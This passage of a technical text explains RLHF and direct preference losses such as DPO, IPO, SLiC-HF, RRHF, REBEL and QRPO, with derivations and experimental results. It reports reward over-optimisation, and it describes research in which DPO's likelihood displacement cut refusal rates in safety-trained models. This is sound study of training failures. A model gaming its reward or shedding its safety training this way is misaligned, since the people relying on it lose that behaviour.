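Its maximum is at a ratio of 1 + ε for a positive advantage and 1 − ε for a negative one, whatever the size of the advantage. Beyond that point the gradient pulls the ratio back, whereas clipping only removes the gradient. With the same RLOO advantages, answer length stayed stable, the length-adjusted win rate reached 11.3% and IFEval accuracy fell only to 55.6%. Much of the drift therefore came from the clipped objective. The experiment didn't include PPO with a critic, so it can't show whether a critic would have prevented the drift.

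The results also limit how widely the finding that clipping hardly matters applies. Ahmadian and colleagues took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy stayed close to the version that had generated the answers. When Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty, training became unstable at around eight passes over each batch and collapsed at 16 in most configurations. Splitting a fresh batch into as many as eight smaller updates did not cause collapse on its own, but combining this with four passes could. Without a critic, it is therefore safer to sample new answers after one or two passes over a batch than to reuse old ones many times.

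## How direct preference losses avoid reward normalisation

RLOO and GRPO remove the critic, but they still sample answers during training and score them with a reward model, so someone still has to choose a reward scale. Direct losses train the policy on preference pairs, much as supervised fine-tuning trains it on demonstrations. In DPO, the best-known direct loss, the reward offset cancels exactly and there are no advantages to whiten. The reward still has a scale, but the labels determine it and β converts it into log-ratios.

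### SLiC-HF and RRHF

The researchers who proposed the first direct losses wanted to reduce memory use and computation as well as avoid PPO's fragility. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, point out that the critic and the reward model can each be as large as the policy, which limits the size of policy that fits in memory. Generating answers inside the training loop slows every step, and tuning takes specialist knowledge. Because Zhao and colleagues considered PPO hard to reproduce, they compared their model's summaries with those from OpenAI's existing PPO model instead of training their own. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, count four models in memory for PPO and one or two for their method. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as "complex and often unstable".

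SLiC-HF raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one until their log-probabilities differ by a margin δ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{sft}} \mid x)$$

The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a good answer $y_{\mathrm{sft}}$. It serves the same purpose as the KL penalty but doesn't require a second copy of the model.

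The preference pairs can come straight from human comparisons, or from a separate model that ranks the policy's own answers before training. Training on human comparisons of other models' summaries led the policy to write longer and longer summaries, without levelling off. Training on ranked samples from the fine-tuned model converged reliably. Human raters preferred the resulting 770-million-parameter model to OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons, although its summaries were slightly longer and an 11-billion-parameter model had ranked the samples. When a reward model chose the pairs instead, the win rate was 56%, which was not statistically significant.

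RRHF takes several answers to each prompt and compares their average log-probabilities per token, $p_i$. Its loss penalises every pair that the policy orders differently from the rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{best}} \mid x)$$

RRHF's loss depends only on the order of the rewards. Adding 5 to them, multiplying them by 10 or applying any other increasing function leaves the loss unchanged, so the rewards don't need normalising. The drawback is that a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. In human comparisons, RRHF beat PPO 27% of the time, lost 25% of the time and tied the rest.

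RRHF has no KL penalty because it normally samples all the answers before training. When Yuan and colleagues sampled from the policy during training instead, the average reward rose from about −1.0 to 0.34, but the answers became friendly and meaningless. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 restored sensible text and lowered the reward to −0.86. Using a fixed set of answers evidently limits over-optimisation.

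Neither loss compares the policy with the reference model. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a good long summary a log-probability of −50 and a poor short one −30. With δ = 1, SLiC-HF has to raise the good summary's log-probability by 21 nats relative to the poor one's, mostly to make up for the difference in length. DPO measures only the change from the reference model, so this initial gap doesn't affect its loss.

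### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO, and therefore from the same best policy, $\pi^*$. PPO approaches this policy by sampling answers and adjusting their probabilities. DPO uses the formula for $\pi^*$ in the other direction, to express the reward in terms of the policy. In logarithms, the formula is

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

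and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the obstacle, because it sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. $Z(x)$ is also the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that estimating this average would take about $10^{40}$ samples at β = 0.1 if the rewards followed a standard normal distribution. Half of the average would come from answers with rewards more than ten standard deviations above the mean, which occur about once in $10^{23}$ samples.

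But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt removes it:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss needs nothing except this difference. Inserting it, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

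$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, as the score. If training has made the policy 20 times as likely as the reference model to give the honest answer about kleicha, and half as likely to give the porridge answer, the log-ratios are 3.0 and −0.7. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, so the model predicts that 59% of labellers would prefer the honest answer. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.53.

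Direct preference training needs no reinforcement learning stage afterwards, because every policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward. Training adjusts the policy until that reward fits the preference comparisons as well as possible.

### Which reward DPO selects

Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that each equivalence class contains exactly one function of the form $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, provided the reference model gives every answer a positive probability.

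Such a function exists in every class because subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward produces it. To see why there is only one, suppose two policies had implicit rewards that differed by a constant for each prompt. For any given prompt, one policy's probabilities would be a fixed multiple of the other's. Both sets sum to 1, so the multiple must be 1 and the policies are the same.

The selected reward satisfies

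$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = 1$$

so its normaliser is 1 for every prompt. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 11 and 10. At β = 1, $\beta \log Z$ is 10.62, and the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. Rewards of 1 and 0 lead to exactly the same pair. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.93. The offset has changed, but the difference is still 1.

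DPO therefore fixes a zero point, but a different one from centring. Under the reference model, the exponentials of the implicit rewards divided by β average 1, while the rewards themselves average less than zero unless the policy and the reference model are identical. A negative mean is therefore normal when a DPO model's implicit reward is used to score reference answers, and does not indicate a fault.

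The theorem guarantees that a suitable probability distribution exists, but not that a given network can represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines DPO when the policy is limited to the distributions its parameters can express.

### Does the missing normaliser make PPO unstable?

Rafailov and colleagues use the same algebra to explain PPO's instability. The quantity $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest value that the penalised objective can reach for the prompt. They call it the soft value function of the reference policy. It lies between the average reward under the reference model, which it approaches when β is large, and the highest reward, which it approaches when β is small. Minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$ is equivalent to

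$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - V^*(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

PPO's usual objective is the same except that it lacks $V^*(x)$. Leaving out this term does not change the best policy, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that its absence makes the gradients noisy. They describe a critic as one way to supply the term, and normalisation by human-written answers as roughly a single-sample estimate of it. They argue that DPO needs no baseline.

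The example with rewards of 11 and 10 supports the argument about noise. The gradients in the table are with respect to the log-odds of the better answer, at β = 1, with the value for a sample of the better answer first:

| Quantity | Start of training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better answer | 50% | 73% |
| Score minus penalty, better answer | 11.00 | 10.62 |
| Score minus penalty, worse answer | 10.00 | 10.62 |
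| Gradients without a baseline | 5.50, −5.00 | 2.86, −7.76 |
| Gradients with the soft value subtracted | 0.19, 0.31 | 0, 0 |

Without a baseline, sampling noise keeps changing the policy even after it reaches the optimum. Subtracting the soft value $V^*(x)$ makes every sample's gradient zero at the optimum, because the score minus the penalty equals $V^*(x)$ for every answer.

Early in training, however, the soft value can be a poor baseline. If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the soft value at β = 0.1 is 5 above their mean. Subtracting it from the first samples' rewards leaves a mean square of 26, compared with 1 after subtracting the mean. A critic predicts the current policy's return, which starts near the average reward and approaches the soft value only as the policy approaches the optimum. A good critic is therefore a better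 baseline at the start.

In the same example, reference answers would have an average implicit reward of −5, so PPO on that reward would start with a large offset and would still benefit from a critic. DPO itself can do without a baseline mainly because it doesn't estimate a policy gradient from sampled rewards.

The comparison with human-written answers is also approximate. With a single sample, $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$ is the reward of that sample, so the estimate would be valid if the reference model, rather than a person, had written the answer. InstructGPT and the summarisation models also subtract the same constant for all prompts, which does not remove the differences between prompts.

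The proofs show that the rewards are equivalent and have the same best policies. The proposed link to unstable PPO runs has not been tested directly. For their sentiment experiments, Rafailov and colleagues improved an existing PPO implementation by normalising the rewards, but they tuned other settings at the same time. Their comparisons of PPO with DPO can't isolate the effect of the normalisation term either, because the two algorithms differ in almost every other way.

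Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, provide indirect evidence by using the soft value in place of a critic. Before training, they sample eight answers per question from the reference model and compute

$$\hat V^*(x) = \beta_1 \log\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta_1}\right)\right)$$

During training, the policy generates one answer per question, and a squared loss pulls $\beta_2$ times its log-ratio towards $r(x,y) - \hat V^*(x)$. Such a small number of samples can be enough because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no long tail. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 76.2% of the competition mathematics problems in the MATH500 test set, compared with 74.4% with PPO. Training took 11 hours rather than the 20.5 hours PPO took.

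The soft value is estimated with $\beta_1 = 0.5$, but training uses $\beta_2 = 0.001$. For a question that the reference model answers correctly half the time, the estimate is 0.72, whereas $\beta_2$ would give 0.999. The mismatch does little harm because the answers come from the current policy. The squared loss then has the gradient of a penalised policy-gradient method with $\hat V^*(x)$ as its baseline, and an error in a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The experiment shows that a precomputed value can replace a critic on such tasks, but it doesn't show that PPO becomes unstable without one. Its rewards of 0 and 1 also lack the arbitrary offsets of a reward model.

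*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) estimates $\log Z(x)$ from a group of the policy's answers and splits the estimate into the group's mean reward and mean log-ratio. RLOO, which subtracts the KL penalty from its reward, uses this kind of baseline.

At the optimum, the implicit reward equals $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$, the advantage of the answer under the best policy, which is another way to see why it contains no offset. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives this by writing $\pi^*$ as the reference model's probability times the exponential of the advantage divided by β. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) applies the result to single steps, so that the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference can be used to score an agent's individual actions. The identity is exact only for the optimal policy, and for a partly trained model the log-ratio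 is an approximation of unknown quality.

### What cancels and what remains

DPO avoids reward normalisation in the sense that offsets cancel and there are no returns to normalise, but the reward scale still matters.

The offsets cancel exactly, even when they differ between prompts, as long as both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. If the answers responded to different prompts, both normalisers would remain in the loss.

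DPO needs no critic or advantage estimates because it doesn't sample answers from the policy and score them. It therefore has no returns for a critic to predict and no token rewards to whiten or clip. The gradient still varies from batch to batch, as in any supervised training. Label noise and the choice of pairs contribute to that variation, but the scale of a reward model's scores does not.

The scale remains because reward differences are still log-odds of preference. Fitting a 73% preference, which is a reward difference of 1, requires

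$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, this gap is 10 nats, which makes the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one about 22,000 times those under the reference model. At β = 0.5, which the paper uses for summarisation, the gap is 2 nats and the factor is 7.4.

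DPO has the same optimum as PPO run with the same β on the raw scores of a well-fitted reward model. If the PPO code whitens the scores first, PPO needs a β divided by their standard deviation to keep that optimum. With a standard deviation of 1.4, as in the 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation models, DPO at β = 0.1 corresponds to PPO at β of about 0.07 on the whitened scores.

PPO also lets practitioners correct the reward scale before training the policy, which DPO does not. If a reward model trains for too long and its scores spread out, they can divide the scores by their standard deviation before starting PPO. In DPO the reward model and the policy are the same network, so by the time the implicit rewards have spread out, the policy has already changed.

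When a reward model labels each pair by marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, the labels lose the scale of its scores, since multiplying every score by 10 would change no label. The labels also imply that everyone prefers the higher-scoring answer, however small the difference in scores, and no finite reward gap fits them perfectly. Drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability would preserve the scale on average.

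### A bounded gradient

The effect of the labels is easiest to see in the gradient. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, although both can fall in absolute terms. The logistic factor weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice:

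| Implicit reward margin | Predicted preference for $y_w$ | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 | Log-ratio gap at β = 0.5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | −10 nats | −2 nats | 0.73 |
| 0 (start) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 10 nats | 2 nats | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 20 nats | 4 nats | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 30 nats | 6 nats | 0.05 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 because the policy and the reference model are initially identical, which makes both log-ratios zero. The weight falls as the policy learns to order the pair correctly.

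Suppose the dataset contains 100 similar pairs and labellers chose the better answer in 73 of them. At a margin of 1, each of those 73 pairs increases the margin with a weight of 0.27, and each of the other 27 decreases it with a weight of 0.73. The totals are equal, so the margin stops changing. With only one such pair and one label, there is no opposing label to decrease the margin, so it can keep growing.

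The weight on each pair's gradient can't exceed 1, whereas an advantage in PPO has no upper limit unless the code clips it. One extreme reward score therefore can't dominate a batch as it can in PPO. The weight doesn't limit the gradients of the log-probabilities, which are sums over tokens, so long answers can still produce large updates, and the learning rate matters as it does in fine-tuning.

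The β in front of the expectation makes the gradient five times smaller at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.5, but Adam largely cancels this constant factor. The lasting effect of β is on the weight, which falls to 0.27 at a gap of 10 nats when β = 0.1 but at a gap of only 2 nats when β = 0.5.

Removing the weight leaves a loss that raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The rejected answer's log-probability has no lower bound, so without a weight that shrinks, training keeps lowering it long after the policy has stopped producing that answer. Rafailov and colleagues included this method, called unlikelihood training, among their baselines. On Reddit posts, it produced summaries that consisted mostly of the word "when" repeated dozens of times. SLiC-HF limits the reductions differently, with a weight that is 1 until the margin reaches δ and 0 afterwards.

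### Regression on reward differences

DPO uses only which answer won. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, keep the reward model and use the size of the difference as well. In each round, the policy $\pi_t$ gives two answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the new policy minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

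η sets the step size for each round, and $1/\eta$ plays the same role as β in DPO. The normaliser cancels as before, so REBEL needs no critic and is unaffected by reward offsets. Gao and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, each answer's reward serves as the other's baseline, much as in RLOO with two answers.

The reward scale still has to be right. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the target gap in log-ratios 10 times as large, just as multiplying η by 10 would. The squared loss also doesn't bound each pair's weight, as DPO does. At the start of a round, the gradient for a pair is proportional to the difference in reward, so a pair in which one response is scored 8 points too high can outweigh several ordinary pairs. Rescaling or clipping the rewards can therefore still be useful.

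Keeping the size of the difference does appear to help. The researchers trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries:

| Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 70.2% | 29.0 |
| PPO | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 53.7% | 64.3 |

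Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison with REBEL, since it uses the same loop and reward model but reduces each reward difference to a win or a loss. It ended with a win rate 7 points lower than REBEL's at almost the same divergence. REBEL's advantage was smaller with Llama-3-8B and identical training pairs. Its first round reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.9% for DPO, and the unadjusted rates were almost equal.

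### What happens without pairs

Both DPO and REBEL need two answers to each prompt to cancel the normaliser. Matrenok and colleagues object that comparing answers in pairs loses information about their absolute quality. If both answers are better than what the policy usually writes, a pairwise loss can still lower the probability of the worse one. Their method, QRPO, trains on single answers. This requires a known normaliser, which QRPO gets by normalising the reward.

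QRPO replaces each score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. For a continuous reward, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scale and offset. The normaliser is then the same for every prompt:

$$Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

Training fits β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability to $q - \beta \log Z$, where $q$ is the fraction of reference answers that an answer beats and $Z$ is the normalising constant. At β = 0.1, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77, so the target log-ratio is 2.3 nats for an answer that beats every reference answer and −2.7 nats for a median answer. The optimal policy is about 1.3 nats from the reference model, far closer than the same β usually implies in DPO, because the reward can't exceed 1.

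QRPO needs reference samples for every prompt, and generating more of them improved its results. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO averaged a pass rate of 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

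## Setting the strength parameter in direct losses, and the failures that remain

DPO has no reward-model scale to set, but it still needs a β, a learning rate and a stopping point. Some failures can occur at any β, because the loss depends only on the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, and very different policies can produce the same difference.

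### Choosing β and the learning rate

The best β depends partly on how much the two answers in each pair differ in quality. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They also made a version of the dataset with a wider quality gap by replacing the rejected answers with ones from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with the preferred answers in a test set. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher β tended to help when the quality gap was wider.

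Wu and colleagues suggest that a low β causes overfitting on easy pairs. This fits the loss, because labels on easy pairs nearly always agree, so the implicit reward margin keeps growing, and at a low β the same margin requires a wider gap in log-ratios. But the experiment also changed where the rejected answers came from. Those in the wider pairs all came from one model, so the policy could have lowered the loss by learning to avoid that model's style.

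The learning rate and β control different parts of a run. Every pair starts with the same gradient weight at any β, so with Adam, runs at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 start out almost identically. At a gap of 3 nats the weights are still close, 0.43 for β = 0.1 and 0.49 for β = 0.01. At 30 nats they are 0.05 and 0.43, and only the run at β = 0.1 has slowed down. If two values of β produce the same log-ratio curves, the learning rate and the number of steps are limiting the drift, and lowering β further will change nothing.

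It therefore makes sense to find a learning rate that makes the loss fall smoothly at β = 0.1, and then keep that rate while varying β. Rafailov and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for DPO, after a warm-up of 150 steps. A reasonable grid for β is 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, which Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) used in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* to compare methods on the Anthropic dialogues. Each run should save several checkpoints within the first epoch, because the best one may come early.

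### What to log

The margin should rise during training, but margins from runs with different β aren't comparable. Dividing the margin by β gives the gap in nats, which is. The margin also hides which answer moved, so the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers need separate curves. At β = 0.1, these three results have the same margin and the same loss:

| Preferred log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Gap | What happened |
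|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −8 | 10 nats | The preferred answer became more likely |
| −5 | −15 | 10 nats | Both became less likely, and other answers gained |
| −60 | −70 | 10 nats | The policy has almost abandoned both answers |

A negative log-ratio for preferred answers is not a fault in itself. Supervised fine-tuning often trains the reference model on the preferred answers, so they resemble samples from it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that their average log-ratio is then roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. In its experiments, win rates rose at first as this average fell, then declined as it fell further.

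Neither curve measures the usual KL divergence, which requires fresh samples from the policy. An independent judge can also assess those samples. The loss cannot replace the judge, because in the same experiments, win rate for DPO and SLiC had little or no correlation with either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly.

### Labels that always agree, and the IPO loss

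If everyone prefers one answer to another, no finite reward difference fits the labels, so the best policy gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identify this as a weakness of DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

People rarely all prefer the same answer, but a small sample of their labels is often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label always appears unanimous. Opposite labels on similar pairs limit the margin only if the network treats those pairs as similar.

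RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem in theory. In practice, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note, regularisation and limited training keep the reward model from fitting such labels perfectly. Its reward differences stay finite, and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes the reward. Instead of log-odds, it uses the probability that an answer beats a random answer from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. This reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. Let $h_\theta$ be the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a set of labelled pairs is

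$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h_\theta(x,y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The gap has a target of $1/(2\beta)$, and the loss pulls it back if it overshoots. If a share $p$ of labellers prefers one answer, the opposing labels lower the best gap to $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. DPO's best gap is the log-odds of $p$ divided by β. At β = 0.1 the two losses give:

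| Share preferring the answer | DPO gap | IPO gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 73% | 10 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 90% | 22 nats | 4.0 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 nats |

A β tuned for DPO is therefore much stricter in IPO. Definitions of IPO also differ. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* writes the loss as $(\beta h_\theta - 1)^2$, which has a target of $1/\beta$ rather than $1/(2\beta)$. Anyone copying a β from another project should check which version that project's code uses.

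Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems without a language model. One problem had three answers, with each pair labelled once and the labels giving a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had given nearly all the probability to the top-ranked answer at every β, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. This shows how the two losses behave when trained to convergence, but DPO training on a language model usually stops after about an epoch, when β still has an effect. In the Pythia runs on direct losses, the final KL divergence clearly depended on β for both DPO and IPO.

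Because its target is finite, IPO can also leave the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens at zero loss whenever the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than the target. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so a preferred answer that starts 8 nats behind ends 3 nats behind. This is a drawback if the aim is to rank answers by their probability, but less clearly so under a KL-penalised objective, which is meant to preserve some of the reference model's preferences, including its lower probabilities for long answers.

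### When both answers lose probability

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer as long as it lowers that of the rejected one more. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

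Shared parameters make this possible. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a hidden vector by that token's output vector, so moving the hidden vector changes every token's score at once. Suppose the preferred answer is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and a step away from negation changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and +1. The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 1 nat, as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains most. The table compares it with an update that leaves "Yes" alone:

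| | Start | "Yes" left alone | Step away from negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 60% | 76% | 41% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 30% | 14% | 8% |
| "Yes" | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Log-ratio gap | 0 | 1 nat | 1 nat |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.644 |

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They fine-tuned each model to answer yes-or-no questions about its opinions, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but this was mostly benign because the probability shifted to variants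 such as lower-case "yes".

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from models that already refused most such prompts, then trained the models with DPO to favour refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The training data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

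A common remedy adds the fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, as SLiC-HF does:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

At λ = 0.1, the total loss in the example starts at 0.744. It falls to 0.672 if "Yes" is left alone and to 0.733 after the step away from negation. With the added term, the better policy now has the lower loss, but the step away from negation still reduces the loss relative to the starting model. That step increases the loss only when λ is above about 0.13, so λ needs tuning too. A given λ has a stronger effect on long answers because their log-probability is a sum over many tokens, unless the code averages over tokens.

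In the refusal experiments, adding this term prevented the drop, but removing the pairs most likely to cause displacement raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues identify such pairs with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

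A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training. On subsets of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, higher scores went with larger falls in the log-probability of the preferred answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict those falls.

The refusal experiments used a length-normalised version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs remained. This filtering discards at least 85% of the dataset, so collecting pairs with clearer differences may be more efficient. Displacement also occurred with IPO, whose finite target limits the gap between two answers but not their total probability.

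### Answers outside the data

Preference pairs do not determine the probabilities of answers outside those pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers in which the data compare only two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two, but any share of the probability can go to the third. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar construction to prove that a policy can minimise the IPO loss perfectly while its KL divergence from the reference model is unbounded.

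Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probability of about 50% each and a third with probability one in a million, and people like the first two equally. A policy that gives the third answer 50% of the time and the others 25% each has the same DPO loss as the reference model, but its KL divergence from that model is 6.2 nats. When training this policy, PPO would sample the third answer about half the time and, at β = 0.1, subtract 1.3 from its reward each time. DPO never samples from the policy, so it doesn't find or penalise that answer.

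Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimum at finite rewards, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences badly. Unanimous labels violate this condition, so they are an important exception to the equivalence. The best policy is unique only if the comparisons also cover all the answers the reference model can give, which no dataset of long answers does. The network must also be able to represent the best policy.

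PPO handles unfamiliar answers only partly better, because its penalty applies to them but the reward model may score them wrongly. DPO policies don't usually jump to arbitrary answers, because training starts from the reference model and changes it in small steps. Where the spare probability goes depends on the network's shared parameters, as with "Yes" above. Sampling new pairs from the current policy adds some unfamiliar answers to the data. This probably helps explain why, in experiments by Gao, Chang and colleagues, iterative DPO beat DPO on a fixed dataset with less than half the KL divergence.

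### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct losses can over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models trained for one epoch on summarising Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training.

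For all three losses, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With low β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse as the divergence grew. Early checkpoints are therefore important when β is small, because the model may be worse by the end of a full epoch.

Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. At the same β, IPO generally diverged less than DPO, but IPO has a finite target and DPO doesn't, so the same β doesn't set the same strength in both losses.

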